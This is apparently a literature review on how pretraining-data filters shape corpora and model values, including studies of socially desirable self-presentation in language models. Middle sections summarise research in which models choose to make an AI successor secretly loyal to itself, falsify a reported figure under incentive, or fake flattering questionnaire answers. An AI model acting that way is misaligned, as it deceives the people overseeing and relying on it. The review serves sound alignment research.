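Geography affected the classifiers' scores less than subject did. In a regression on the scores from the Reddit-link classifier, pages from news sites scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than pages from art sites. Compared with pages from Africa, pages from Europe scored only 0.09 higher and pages from Asia scored about the same. Pages by individuals scored 0.09 higher than pages by organisations. Even with all these factors, the regression explained less than 8% of the variation in scores.

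The largest regional gaps came from the filters that identify English, which don't measure approval. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to drop a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. Some of the dropped pages were in two languages. Others were in English but contained names of people, places or products that the filter misclassified as another language. When an approval filter runs after a language filter, the language filter has therefore already removed many bilingual writers.

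The researchers also looked for a link between a country's filter scores and its gross domestic product. They found weak correlations for three filters, but these disappeared when they left out China, which has a very high total output and very low scores. So the filters' preference for prestigious occupations does not extend to a general preference for rich countries, at least among sites with an English about page.

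### African American Language and word blocklists

Neither study measured the race of individual writers directly. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used software to detect African American Language in 12 public training corpora. This dialect of English has its own grammar, in which "he be driving", for example, describes a habit. They found very little of it, and the corpora with the loosest filtering had the most.

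| Corpus | How developers chose its pages | Pages detected as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Crawl, relatively little filtering | 0.18% |
| C4 without its blocklist | Crawl, rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Crawl, rules and a blocklist | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | Links from Reddit | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | Crawl, rules | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | FineWeb pages that a classifier rates as educational | 0.0009% |

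FineWeb-Edu is a version of FineWeb filtered for educational content. The filter appears to have cut the share of pages detected as African American Language to about a thirtieth of FineWeb's, though it reflects a developer's standard rather than an audience's approval. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality. Most were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language, particularly in social media posts and song lyrics.

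These percentages need a large correction. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge a sample of the texts from C4 that the software had labeled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts detected with the lowest confidence, but in only 23% of those detected with the highest. Many of the others were lists of search terms and musicians' names. A filter that removed such lists would appear to remove African American Language, so spam may account for part of the gap between loosely and strictly filtered corpora.

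A filter can remove a disproportionate share of a community's writing even if it takes no account of popularity or good style. C4's developers dropped every page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual and obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that this rule removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language, and Deas and colleagues confirm it. By their counts, the blocklist cut the number of pages detected as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, while the corpus as a whole lost about 8% of its pages.

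The two kinds of filter do not always remove the same things. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) identified the well-known people mentioned in samples of the August 2024 crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, then counted how many of these mentions each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Western women |
|---|---|---|
| The blocklist used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
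| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Classifier trained on OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% |

The blocklist removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, partly because it caught sentences about pornographic actors. The classifiers removed more mentions of men. Women made up about 21% of mentions in the unfiltered samples, and the OpenWebText classifier would raise this to about 25%. These figures describe the people mentioned on the pages, who are mostly famous, and not who wrote the pages.

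Stranisci and Hardmeier also counted the sentences that blocklists and toxicity detectors flagged as harmful. The OpenWebText classifier kept 55% of all the sentences in the test but 69% of the flagged ones, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of the text after filtering. This is evidence against the idea that selecting text similar to what audiences approve of makes a corpus less harmful. However, the detectors can flag a news report about a hate crime as easily as an insult, and a classifier that favours news would keep many such reports.

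### American and British English

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) measured how American the English in training data is in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* They compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as different spellings of the same word, and counted them in six pretraining corpora. They also checked how often short phrases from the corpora appear in American and British books. By this second measure, the corpora were 72% to 80% American.

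Nayeem and Rafiei's corpus audit didn't compare text before and after filtering, so it can't establish whether filters caused the imbalance it found. The websites in *AboutMe* give a rough idea of the balance without any quality filter. About 3 million of them are in the United States and 800,000 in the United Kingdom, so the American share of the two is 79%. Adding India, Australia and other countries that mostly follow British spelling would lower that share, but most of the imbalance could still come from who publishes on the web in English.

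Approval filters might even push slightly away from American spelling. Wikipedia had the lowest share of American spelling of the six corpora, and British newspapers and broadcasters are among the most common sources in OpenWebText. A classifier that takes its good examples from these collections is unlikely to favor American spelling.

The imbalance also appears in post-training data. Nayeem and Rafiei examined 21 public post-training datasets and found that 76% of the matched forms were American. The figure was 81% in the datasets that record which answers people or models prefer, or that teach safe behaviour. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models, and all of them also favoured standard American English when continuing a text that began in African American English. This result does not show whether the preference came from the pretraining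 corpus or from post-training.

### What this implies for self-presentation

Most of the writing that these classifiers favour is not about its author. A correspondent reporting on an election, for example, does not claim to be generous or brave. Newspapers do try to appear reliable, partly through their style guides, but they are presenting an institution rather than an individual writer, and their editors settle the style before any reader votes.

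The runner's post about his first five kilometres did well because readers liked the way he told his own story. A filter that passed on this reward for self-display would have to favour personal stories that audiences liked over those they ignored. The school newspaper study instead found that the GPT-3 classifier slightly disfavours text with "I" or "you" in it, which would make both kinds of story less common. A model trained on the filtered text would have fewer examples of ordinary people talking about themselves and might learn a drier voice, as the rewriting test by Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also suggests.

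The Reddit-link classifier is a partial exception. One subject group in *AboutMe*, whose typical words are "blog", "like" and "love", presumably consists mainly of personal blogs. The strict version of the filter nearly doubled this group's share of pages, from 1.7% to 3.2%. The lenient version, which drops only the worst-scoring pages, removed 16% of the group, compared with the 10% expected if it treated all groups alike. The classifier therefore seems to separate blogs that resemble what Reddit users link to from those that don't. The published results don't show whether the favoured blogs are more boastful, more modest or simply longer.

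Performances of a dialect can survive filtering where everyday speech does not. Much of the African American Language that Deas and colleagues examined in C4 was unlike ordinary conversation. Some of it was hip-hop lyrics, and some came from the social media accounts of companies imitating the dialect. Annotators judged that more than a quarter of the texts might be inappropriate for a model to produce, although they often disagreed about which ones. A model trained on this material learns the dialect partly from performers and marketers.

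The researchers ran the filters on another page from each site instead of its about page, which would make a better test. People and companies wrote these 10.3 million about pages to make a good impression on strangers. Scoring them would show whether a classifier trained on approved text prefers a modest self-description to a boastful one by a person in the same occupation.

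## Experiments on how selected text changes a model's values

To test whether a model takes on the voice or values of selected text, researchers train models on different texts and then ask them the same questions. A full pretraining run is expensive, so most of these experiments use continued pretraining, in which an existing model is trained further to predict the next token in a much smaller body of text. Because the new text comes last and isn't mixed with other text, it probably has a larger effect than it would as a small part of a full corpus.

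Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, used this method to study political opinion. They continued pretraining existing models on partisan news and Reddit discussions, which they chose for their politics rather than their score. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, list this among several studies that found researchers can slightly shift a model's political leaning.

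### Training on popular posts from X

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025, since revised) came closer to testing approval itself. The researchers started from a million public posts on Twitter (now X) and defined a post's popularity as its total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. One training set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with a popularity above 500, a level about 3% of posts reach. The other contained posts of more than 100 tokens, roughly the longest 1%, with a popularity of zero. Only 1.22 million tokens were available for the second set, so the researchers cut the first to the same size.

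The experiment used four models that had already been post-trained as assistants. Each model went through its posts three times and then had a short round of instruction tuning on 5,000 examples. The "untouched" models in the table below are copies that had only the instruction tuning.

Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a test of about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on eight traits. Assistants tend to describe themselves flatteringly, so its questions are about what a model would do in a situation, not what it is like. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example in which someone asks whether it is okay to destroy another person's business as payback. Two of the four possible replies suggest something constructive, and the other two suggest sabotage and spreading rumours. Scores run from 0 to 100, and random picks would score about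 50.

| Model | Narcissism, popular posts | Narcissism, ignored posts | Narcissism, untouched | Psychopathy, popular posts | Psychopathy, ignored posts | Psychopathy, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.0 | 21.9 | 33.5 | 75.7 | 39.7 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13.3 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 30.0 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 4.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 19.9 | 12.0 | 27.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 21.5 |

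After training on popular posts, Llama 3 8B chose narcissistic replies more than twice as often as after training on ignored ones, and it chose psychopathic replies most of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B, a model of similar size, barely changed. Llama accounts for about 60% of the total gap between popular and ignored posts across the four models for narcissism, and nearly 80% for psychopathy. The most consistent effect was smaller: agreeableness was lower after popular posts in all four models, by 11 points in Llama and by 2 to 3 points in the others.

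The scores are also rather erratic. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on mixtures of the two sets, and its psychopathy score was 39.7 with no popular posts, 29.4 when they made up half of the text, and 74.1 when they made up 80%. Narcissism rose more smoothly, but most of the rise came between 80% and 100%. The paper reports only one score for each mixture, so it is hard to tell a threshold from noise. The untouched Qwen 3 4B is a doubtful baseline because its scores of 55.9 on agreeableness and 53.1 on conscientiousness are close to what guessing would produce. It may not have been answering the questions properly.

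### Popularity, length and the comparison text

The ignored posts also raised Llama's psychopathy score, from 2.2 to 39.7, which is about half the rise after popular posts. They lowered its narcissism score from 33.5 to 21.9. Popular posts raised narcissism by 13.5 points from the same starting score, which is roughly half the gap in narcissism scores between the two sets of posts.

Long posts that nobody reacted to are an odd kind of text. About 14% of them were exact copies of other posts in the set, compared with 5% of the popular ones, which suggests that automated accounts wrote some of the ignored posts. Also, a developer who didn't filter by popularity would get something like a random sample, not the most ignored posts. Xing and colleagues trained Llama on a random sample of posts, and on the same amount of text from C4, the web corpus filtered mostly by rules. They report how well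 these versions answered school science questions with step-by-step reasoning, and how readily they complied with harmful requests, but not their personality scores.

| Text used for continued pretraining | Science questions answered correctly | Risk score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 61.4 |
| Long, ignored posts | 72.1% | 68.0 |
| C4 | 66.6% | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8% | 83.1 |
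| Short, popular posts | 57.2% | 88.8 |

Any further training made Llama less safe, and random posts caused most of the increase in risk that popular posts did. Selecting for short, popular posts raised the risk score about 6 points more than random posts did. The selection affected reasoning more, lowering scores by nearly 10 points. If the personality scores behaved like the risk scores, comparing popular posts with ignored ones would greatly overstate how much a popularity filter changes a model's character.

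The experiment also varied length and popularity together. To separate them, Xing and colleagues compared short posts with long ones regardless of popularity, and popular posts with ignored ones regardless of length. Length made a difference of 28.6 points in risk, and popularity 6.4. On science questions popularity mattered more, with a difference of 16.6 points against 10.0 for length. Again they give no personality scores. Choosing a manipulative or cruel reply seems more like agreeing to a harmful request than like failing a science question, so the shortness of the posts may have changed Llama's personality more than their popularity did. Nobody has checked this.

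Xing and colleagues had a good reason to combine popularity and shortness. A post can be popular because its author is famous, and a short post can be meaningless, so they wanted text that was both easy to consume and widely noticed. The combination suits their aim of testing whether the typical viral post harms a model, but it makes the study less useful for judging audience-approval filters, most of which don't favour posts of under 30 tokens. Dolma's rules for Reddit comments excluded such short texts.

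### Undesirable traits and the two predictions

In most of the comparisons, popular posts lowered agreeableness or raised narcissism or psychopathy. This is the opposite of what we would expect if approved text made models look more virtuous than people are. Higher narcissism fits the rival prediction that approval makes models more self-promoting, although psychopathy in this test means callousness, not boasting.

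Differences between the posts could explain this. In samples of 5,000 posts from each set, the popular posts used words such as "I" and "my" about four times as often, and software rated them roughly three times as negative. These differences may come from the posts' length rather than their popularity. The gap in first-person words is also much wider than the GPT-3 filter's modest effect.

Popularity on X is also a poor measure of approval. The total includes replies and quotes, so a post that thousands of people attacked can count as popular. Engagement ranking favours angry posts for human readers too. The result may not apply to upvotes on Reddit.

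In a second version of the experiment, Xing and colleagues ignored popularity and had the language model GPT-4o-mini pick out low-quality posts. Its instructions listed clickbait, exaggerated claims, and posts that show off success, holidays or good looks. Human judges agreed with 76% of its choices. Llama's narcissism score was slightly lower after training on the low-quality posts than on the high-quality ones (20.9 against 24.2), the opposite of the expected result if models learned to boast from boastful text. Its agreeableness was higher (82.0 against 70.6), but its psychopathy score rose from 25.8 to 46.1. Narcissism was also lower in both Qwen 2.5 models, and higher only in Qwen 3. Showing off was only one of several criteria for low quality, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of boasting on its own.

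Xing and colleagues also tried to undo the damage to Llama by increasing the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which had nearly five times as many tokens as the popular posts. Llama still scored 17 points below its untouched version on the science questions, and 17 points worse on harmful requests. This is some evidence that later training doesn't easily remove what a model has learned from bad text. But they used general instructions, without any training on human preferences or safety, and Llama had already been through its original post-training when it was trained on the posts. Developers normally do post-training after the model has learned from its pretraining corpus, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an effect of that corpus would survive full post-training.

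### Does the kind of corpus change a model's personality?

Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, tested a wider range of text by continuing to pretrain the base version of Llama 3 8B separately on eleven mixtures from The Pile. Each mixture had roughly 68.6 million tokens, about 56 times as many as in the experiment with posts from X. They then gave each version a 1,000-item personality questionnaire, in which answers about how well a description fits are scored from 1 to 5.

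Some of the mixtures contained text that EleutherAI had selected with the help of an audience, which allows a rough comparison.

| Text used for continued pretraining | How EleutherAI had selected it | Extraversion | Agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.33 | 3.07 |
| Stack Exchange and GitHub | Upvoted answers, starred projects | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| Hacker News and GitHub | Comments with many replies, starred projects | 2.91 | 3.11 |
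| American court documents | By source | 2.96 | 2.86 |
| Old books from Project Gutenberg | By source | 3.16 | 3.03 |

Upvoted answers seem to have made the model less agreeable, but court documents did so just as much. Extraversion fell with all eleven mixtures, so further training on almost any text may lower it.

The differences are also close to what chance would produce. If the questions divide evenly over five traits, each score is the average of about 200 answers, and gaps of up to a quarter of a point between two versions could easily be due to chance. No version's agreeableness score differed from the original's by more than that. Random answers would average 3 on every trait, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages were between 3.07 and 3.33, with standard deviations between 1.32 and 1.44. Base models continue text and do not naturally answer questions about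 themselves, so these scores may hardly reflect a personality.

Wang and colleagues also trace the scores to features of the text. They suggest, for example, that text with many commands makes a model more extraverted. But the mixture with the most commands, made up of mathematics and scientific papers, produced an extraversion score of 2.99, well below the original model's 3.33. They acknowledge this and attribute it to the frequent "we" in mathematical writing. With only eleven mixtures and five measured features, such an explanation is easy to find after seeing the results. A firmer test would change one feature at a time, for instance by rewriting the same text with and without commands. They also don't report any instruction tuning after the continued pretraining, so the study can't show whether an assistant would keep the differences.

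### Pretraining on text about AI

Tice and colleagues avoided the weaknesses of continued pretraining by training models from scratch. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They wanted to know whether a model picks up its behaviour partly from what people write about AI. If most of that text describes machines that deceive their makers, a model told that it is an AI might predict that it should do the same.

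Researchers trained four versions of a language model. The first learned from the full corpus. The second learned from the corpus after a list of blocked terms had been used to remove 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two learned from the full corpus plus documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of the tokens. For the third version, these added documents described AI systems that behave badly in high-stakes situations. For the fourth, they described systems that consider the bad option and reject it.

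The test presented 4,174 such situations, each with a choice between two actions. In one situation, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table gives the results for the 2,671 situations that the added documents covered.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, base model | Bad action chosen, after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 34% |
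| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9% |

The team gave the post-trained models an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, which accounts for part of the difference between the two columns. On the other 1,503 questions, which drew on textbooks and had no matching documents, the documents about good behaviour still lowered the base model's rate from 40% to 6%, while those about bad behaviour made no difference.

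This is the best evidence that a small change in pretraining text can alter what a model chooses to do and that the effect can survive post-training. A filter for approved text may not have a similar effect, because the added documents told the model directly how an AI behaves in situations close to those in the test. Tice and colleagues also tried midtraining on stories in which friendly AI companions join the characters of old novels, which worked much less well. Text that only sets a good example therefore had a weak influence on their models, and most upvoted writing is even less related to how an AI should behave, since people wrote it about other things.

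The results for personality are more relevant to voice, but they are weaker. Before post-training, the model trained on documents about good behaviour scored lower on psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people) than the model trained on the ordinary corpus. There was little difference on the five broad traits that psychologists usually measure, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Tice and colleagues found that post-training removed most of the effect on personality. Some of the base models' scores were also hard to interpret. The model with the lowest scores on all three undesirable traits was trained on the filtered corpus with documents about *bad* behaviour added, and the team attributes the filtered model's rather high scores to near-random answers.

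Whether the effects of pretraining survive post-training therefore seems to depend on what the model learned. Pretraining had a lasting effect on the model's choices in situations the text described explicitly, but its effect on general character mostly disappeared. One possible reason, which the team gives for a related puzzle, is that its post-training data dealt with misuse and toxic language but hardly touched on deception or seeking power. Post-training may change only what it addresses. If so, a boastful or pious manner is more likely to disappear than an unusual belief, because developers pay close attention to how an assistant talks.

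Timing also mattered. When the team added the documents about bad behaviour only in the last 1% of training, the base model chose the bad action 73.5% of the time, despite seeing only about a tenth as many of these documents as the version in the table. This supports the suspicion that experiments with continued pretraining, including the one with posts from X, make selected text look more influential than it would be in an ordinary corpus.

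All four versions probably share one approval filter, because their web text came from DCLM. Any style that DCLM's classifier favours would appear in all four, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

### Do base models share the opinions of Reddit's users?

If Reddit votes strongly shaped a corpus, a base model trained on it should resemble the voters, who were mostly young men when OpenAI collected WebText. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the survey answers of models of GPT-3's generation with those of American demographic groups. The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views, which does not obviously describe Reddit's users. The models in general matched people over 65 poorly, as the hypothesis predicts, but this could also be because older people probably write less of the web.

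Ceron and colleagues give newer and more detailed evidence, but only on politics. They sampled about 145,000 to 474,000 documents from each of six training sets and had language models label them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Three of these sets are useful here because their developers selected text in such different ways.

| Corpus | Role of approval in selecting it | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
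|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Helped select about 41% of the text | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | None beyond the crawler's preference for linked sites | 2.27 |
| Olmo 3's pretraining corpus | Classifier scores for web pages | 1.77 |

The Pile, which relies most on Reddit votes, leans furthest to the left, but RefinedWeb leans nearly as far and doesn't use them. All the corpora lean the same way on each of eight policy issues, such as welfare and migration. Votes may have strengthened the lean a little, but most of it would have come from the web or the labelling method anyway. The corpora also differ in more than their filters. The Pile, for example, includes research papers and court documents.

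To measure the models' positions, Ceron and colleagues asked them to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They varied the wording and repeated the questions, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. The models' positions on the eight issues had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in their training text, where 1 would be a perfect match.

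This result is less informative than it sounds because the pretraining corpora agree with one another even more closely, at 0.96, so a model trained on one of them would match the others almost as well. The weakest match was 0.66, for Pythia, which was trained on The Pile. With only eight issues, the true value could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.93. Pythia gave many invalid answers and took no clear position on four issues. On migration it leaned slightly towards restriction, unlike the other models. So the model with the most text chosen by Reddit voters had the least distinct opinions. This does not support the hypothesis, but an older model that often fails to answer is a poor test of it.

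Post-training did not remove the political lean. In the Olmo 3 models, the only ones that allow this comparison, positions kept the same direction from the base model to the finished assistant and generally became stronger. The post-training data contained fewer political documents than the pretraining corpus, but their lean was much stronger, with 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one in the instruction-tuning data. An assistant's politics could therefore come from either stage. Ceron and colleagues stress that their correlations do not show that changing the text would change the model.

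### The missing experiment

To settle whether an audience-approval filter changes a model's values, a team could train the same model with and without the filter, give both versions identical post-training, and test their values before and after post-training. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, though a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

Researchers train matched models with and without filters, but usually to see which performs better. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered pretraining data and concluded that, with enough computing power, it is best not to filter. Ben Allal and colleagues tested their filter based on GitHub stars only on programming problems. Developers who kept models like these could give them a personality test or a survey with little extra work.

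OpenWebText2, with its rejected pages, would suit the experiment well if a team could find a working copy. The team would train one model on the approved pages and another on an equally large random sample of all the pages. Any difference between the two could still come from length or subject, as in the experiment with posts from X, so the team should also train a third model on a random sample with the same lengths and subjects as the approved pages. If this model still differed from the one trained on approved pages, that would be much stronger evidence that votes favour a voice or a set of values.

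The tests would need to separate the two predictions. Situations like those in TRAIT measure callousness and vanity, but not overconfidence. To measure overconfidence, a researcher could ask factual questions and compare each model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Open prompts would help measure self-presentation, since they leave the choice of voice to the model. Given the opening "Today I finished my first five-kilometre race", a model trained on approved pages might write a triumphant story more often than one trained on a random sample. Judges who didn't know which model wrote each story could count the boastful ones.

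The differences might be small. TRAIT has about 1,000 questions for each trait. If two models would each typically choose the undesirable reply in 20% of them, chance alone could easily separate their scores by 3 or 4 points. Two models trained on the same text can also turn out differently because training starts from random numbers. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat their runs, which they estimated at about $35,000 each, including post-training. At that scale, three repeats of each of the three models would cost about $315,000. The filtered pages of OpenWebText2 hold only about 16 billion tokens, or 3% of what the models in that study were trained on. An experiment on this corpus would therefore be far cheaper, but its models would be closer to GPT-2 than to a current assistant.

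## Socially desirable self-presentation in models and its possible causes

Assistants tend to describe themselves as kinder, calmer and better organised than people describe themselves. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gave three OpenAI models a standard personality questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 for people. For neuroticism, the tendency to worry and get upset, it averaged 1.98, compared with 3.04 for people. GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness, about one and a half standard deviations above the human average of 3.55. Both models scored almost exactly the same as people on extraversion.

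This profile looks more virtuous than boastful, although extraversion measures sociability rather than boasting. Approval filters could have produced it, but so could post-training or the habits of people who write for readers.

### How researchers measure a flattering answer

People overstate their height and understate their drinking. Most traits have no known true value to check answers against, so psychologists vary the test conditions and see whether the answers change. In an instructed-faking study, people fill in the same questionnaire twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. A factorial survey hides the purpose of the questions. People rate short descriptions of invented individuals whose sex, religion or nationality varies at random, so nobody has to state an opinion of foreigners or Muslims outright.

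One item in a widely used questionnaire is "Make plans and stick to them". A runner who skipped half of his training might well rate this as a very accurate description of himself. He would get the same score whether he was lying or believed it.

These methods carry over easily to language models, which can answer the same question hundreds of times with no memory of the previous attempt. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, used this lack of memory to vary how much of a test a model could see. They split a 100-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) into batches and opened a new session for each one. A model that sees one question per session has little sign that it is taking a personality test, but the purpose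 is obvious when it sees 20.

GPT-4's answers became more flattering as the batches grew. When the batch size increased from one to 20, its conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 88% of the population.

The comparison across models used batches of one and ten.

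| Model | Average shift towards desirable answers, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |

Among models from the same company, the larger or newer model shifted more. The pattern is less consistent across companies, since Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, shifted less than text-davinci-002, which is two years older.

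Salecha and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply agreeing with whatever they read. They reworded every item as its opposite, so that agreeing would lower the score on a desirable trait. GPT-4's answers still moved in the flattering direction, but by 0.54 standard deviations instead of 1.22. Agreement therefore can't explain the whole effect, though about half of it depended on which way the items were worded. Paraphrasing the items and shuffling their order made little difference.

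### What the one-question baseline measures

The shift is measured from GPT-4's answers to one question at a time, when its averages for the five traits were between 2.87 and 3.64, close to the neutral answer of 3. GPT-4 may have had no settled answer to an isolated question, in which case the shift partly reflects the difference between a noncommittal reply and the assistant's usual character.

The same difficulty arises in a study of health questionnaires. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, asked four models to answer as a random member of the public, first one item at a time and then with the whole questionnaire in view. The full questionnaire produced healthier answers in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the answers given one item at a time were implausibly unhealthy. On a depression scale that runs to 27, those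 answers averaged 13.5 to 17.5, compared with about 3 in surveys of the general population. With the whole scale in view, the models averaged 5.6 to 11.2, which is more flattering but also much closer to real people. Similarly, scores on a lifestyle questionnaire rose from around 60 to between 71 and 75, near the published human average of 73.9.

Answers can therefore become more socially desirable without becoming less accurate. O'Malley uses the human averages only for orientation and warns that the design can't isolate the effect of a model recognising a test. A longer prompt might also make a model respond in a clinical manner, or items with different emotional tones might offset one another.

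### Questionnaires that leave less room for flattery

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, applied the instructed-faking method to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played 50 invented people with preset personalities and answered 60 statements twice, once told to be honest and once told to make a really good impression.

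Okada and colleagues tried two formats. In the usual one, the model rates each statement from 1 to 7. In the other, it sees two statements about different traits and says which fits better and by how much. They paired statements that were equally desirable, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", which both have a desirability rating of 9 out of 9. A respondent who wants to look good can give both statements top marks on a rating scale but has to choose between them in a pair. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements' desirability, and in a check on 100 adjectives their ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's.

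The measure of faking is the average change in a trait score between the two instructions, divided by the standard deviation of that change across the 50 personas. If a score rises by 0.8 on average and the individual rises have a standard deviation of 0.4, the effect is 2. Salecha and colleagues divided by the spread among people instead, so their figures aren't comparable with these. The divisor makes a large difference. GPT-4o mini's shift on O'Malley's depression scale is 8.1 standard deviations of the model's own answers, which vary little, but 3.4 standard deviations of people's answers.

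The instruction to impress produced a statistically clear shift in all 45 combinations of model and trait with ratings, but in only four with matched pairs. The personas' intended personalities were recovered somewhat less accurately with matched pairs, partly because they yield 30 answers rather than 60, but most models' results were still acceptable.

The models were told to fake their answers, so the experiment shows that they can tell which answers look good and can act on this when using rating scales. It doesn't show how favorably they present themselves without being told to. Comparing rating scales with choices between equally desirable statements could still help test a filter. If training on filtered text teaches a model to present itself favorably, its ratings should rise while its choices stay much the same.

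### Stated values and actual choices

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those they reveal by choosing, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. According to the paper, stated preferences often reflect ideals or socially desirable answers. If training on writing that audiences approved of taught models only to describe themselves flatteringly, their choices should be less socially desirable than the preferences they state.

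Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, looked for this gap with 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, they had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write possible responses, each expressing one of ten basic values, such as benevolence or power. Ten post-trained models and 47 people picked among the responses and also filled in a standard questionnaire about the same values. On the questionnaire, the models ranked benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare high, and power and achievement low. The correlation between questionnaire and choices was only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values to compare, that difference means little, and the models look about as inconsistent as the people.

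Some apparent hypocrisy in models, where the values they state differ from those they favor in dilemmas, comes from forcing them to rank values when they have no stable ranking. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values with the values they favored in 3,000 dilemmas. When models had to name a preference in every abstract comparison, the match was often poor. Letting them answer "depends" or "equal", and excluding those answers, raised the correlation for the largest Llama 3.1 model from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation for many models to around zero or below, because few definite choices remained.

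*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares a model's verdict on a particular case, rather than its abstract values, with its action in the same case. In one scenario, a hospital employee called Dana must report an average waiting time. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. Olmo 3 7B, the smaller of the Allen Institute's models, consistently judged that Dana should enter 38, but when it played Dana, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 attempts.

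In 19% of the scenarios where pressure had some effect, the model usually took the action it had judged wrong, compared with 10% in versions without the incentive. The difference is borderline, with a margin of error that reaches zero, though a more sensitive measure based on the model's probabilities for each option gave a clearer result. The scenarios were selected because the model wavered or contradicted itself in them, so 19% isn't an estimate of how often it contradicts itself in general.

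Having models reason before they answer has given mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson found that reasoning about the stakes moved the choice back towards the model's own judgment in both models that showed the gap. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) tested 4,941 scenarios and found that a gap between values and actions persisted even with explicit reasoning. Rewriting the finished reply helped more than intervening in the reasoning.

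### Four explanations

Approval filters may contribute to socially desirable self-presentation because readers' preferences reach the model through votes and classifiers, and in DCLM's case also through examples of assistants' answers. The results from Tice and colleagues suggest that even a small share of the training text can matter. The larger shifts in newer models would also fit this explanation, since developers adopted stricter classifiers in the same years. But developers also expanded post-training in those years, and GPT-3's classifier slightly disfavoured text containing "I" or "you", which is where people describe themselves.

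Models may learn to describe themselves flatteringly even from unfiltered data. People write nearly everything on the web for others to read, and an unfiltered crawl is full of CVs, dating profiles and company "About us" pages. Salecha and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest on well-known questionnaires such as the Big Five, because the training data contains so much about them. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the models' average questionnaire answers had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the 47 people, so the values in the models' answers are largely the ones people claim. However, all ten models had been through post-training, which may have preserved or created this similarity.

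Researchers most often attribute socially desirable self-presentation in models to post-training. Human raters prefer considerate answers, and developers also write instructions that ask for them. *PACIFIC* (2026) is an example of how readily people accept this explanation. A model that had to infer users' personalities from their preferences always recognised high scores on a trait, but it recognised low ones at most 40% of the time. The paper attributes this to reinforcement learning from human feedback and cites Salecha and colleagues, who tested no base models and left the effect of preference training to future research.

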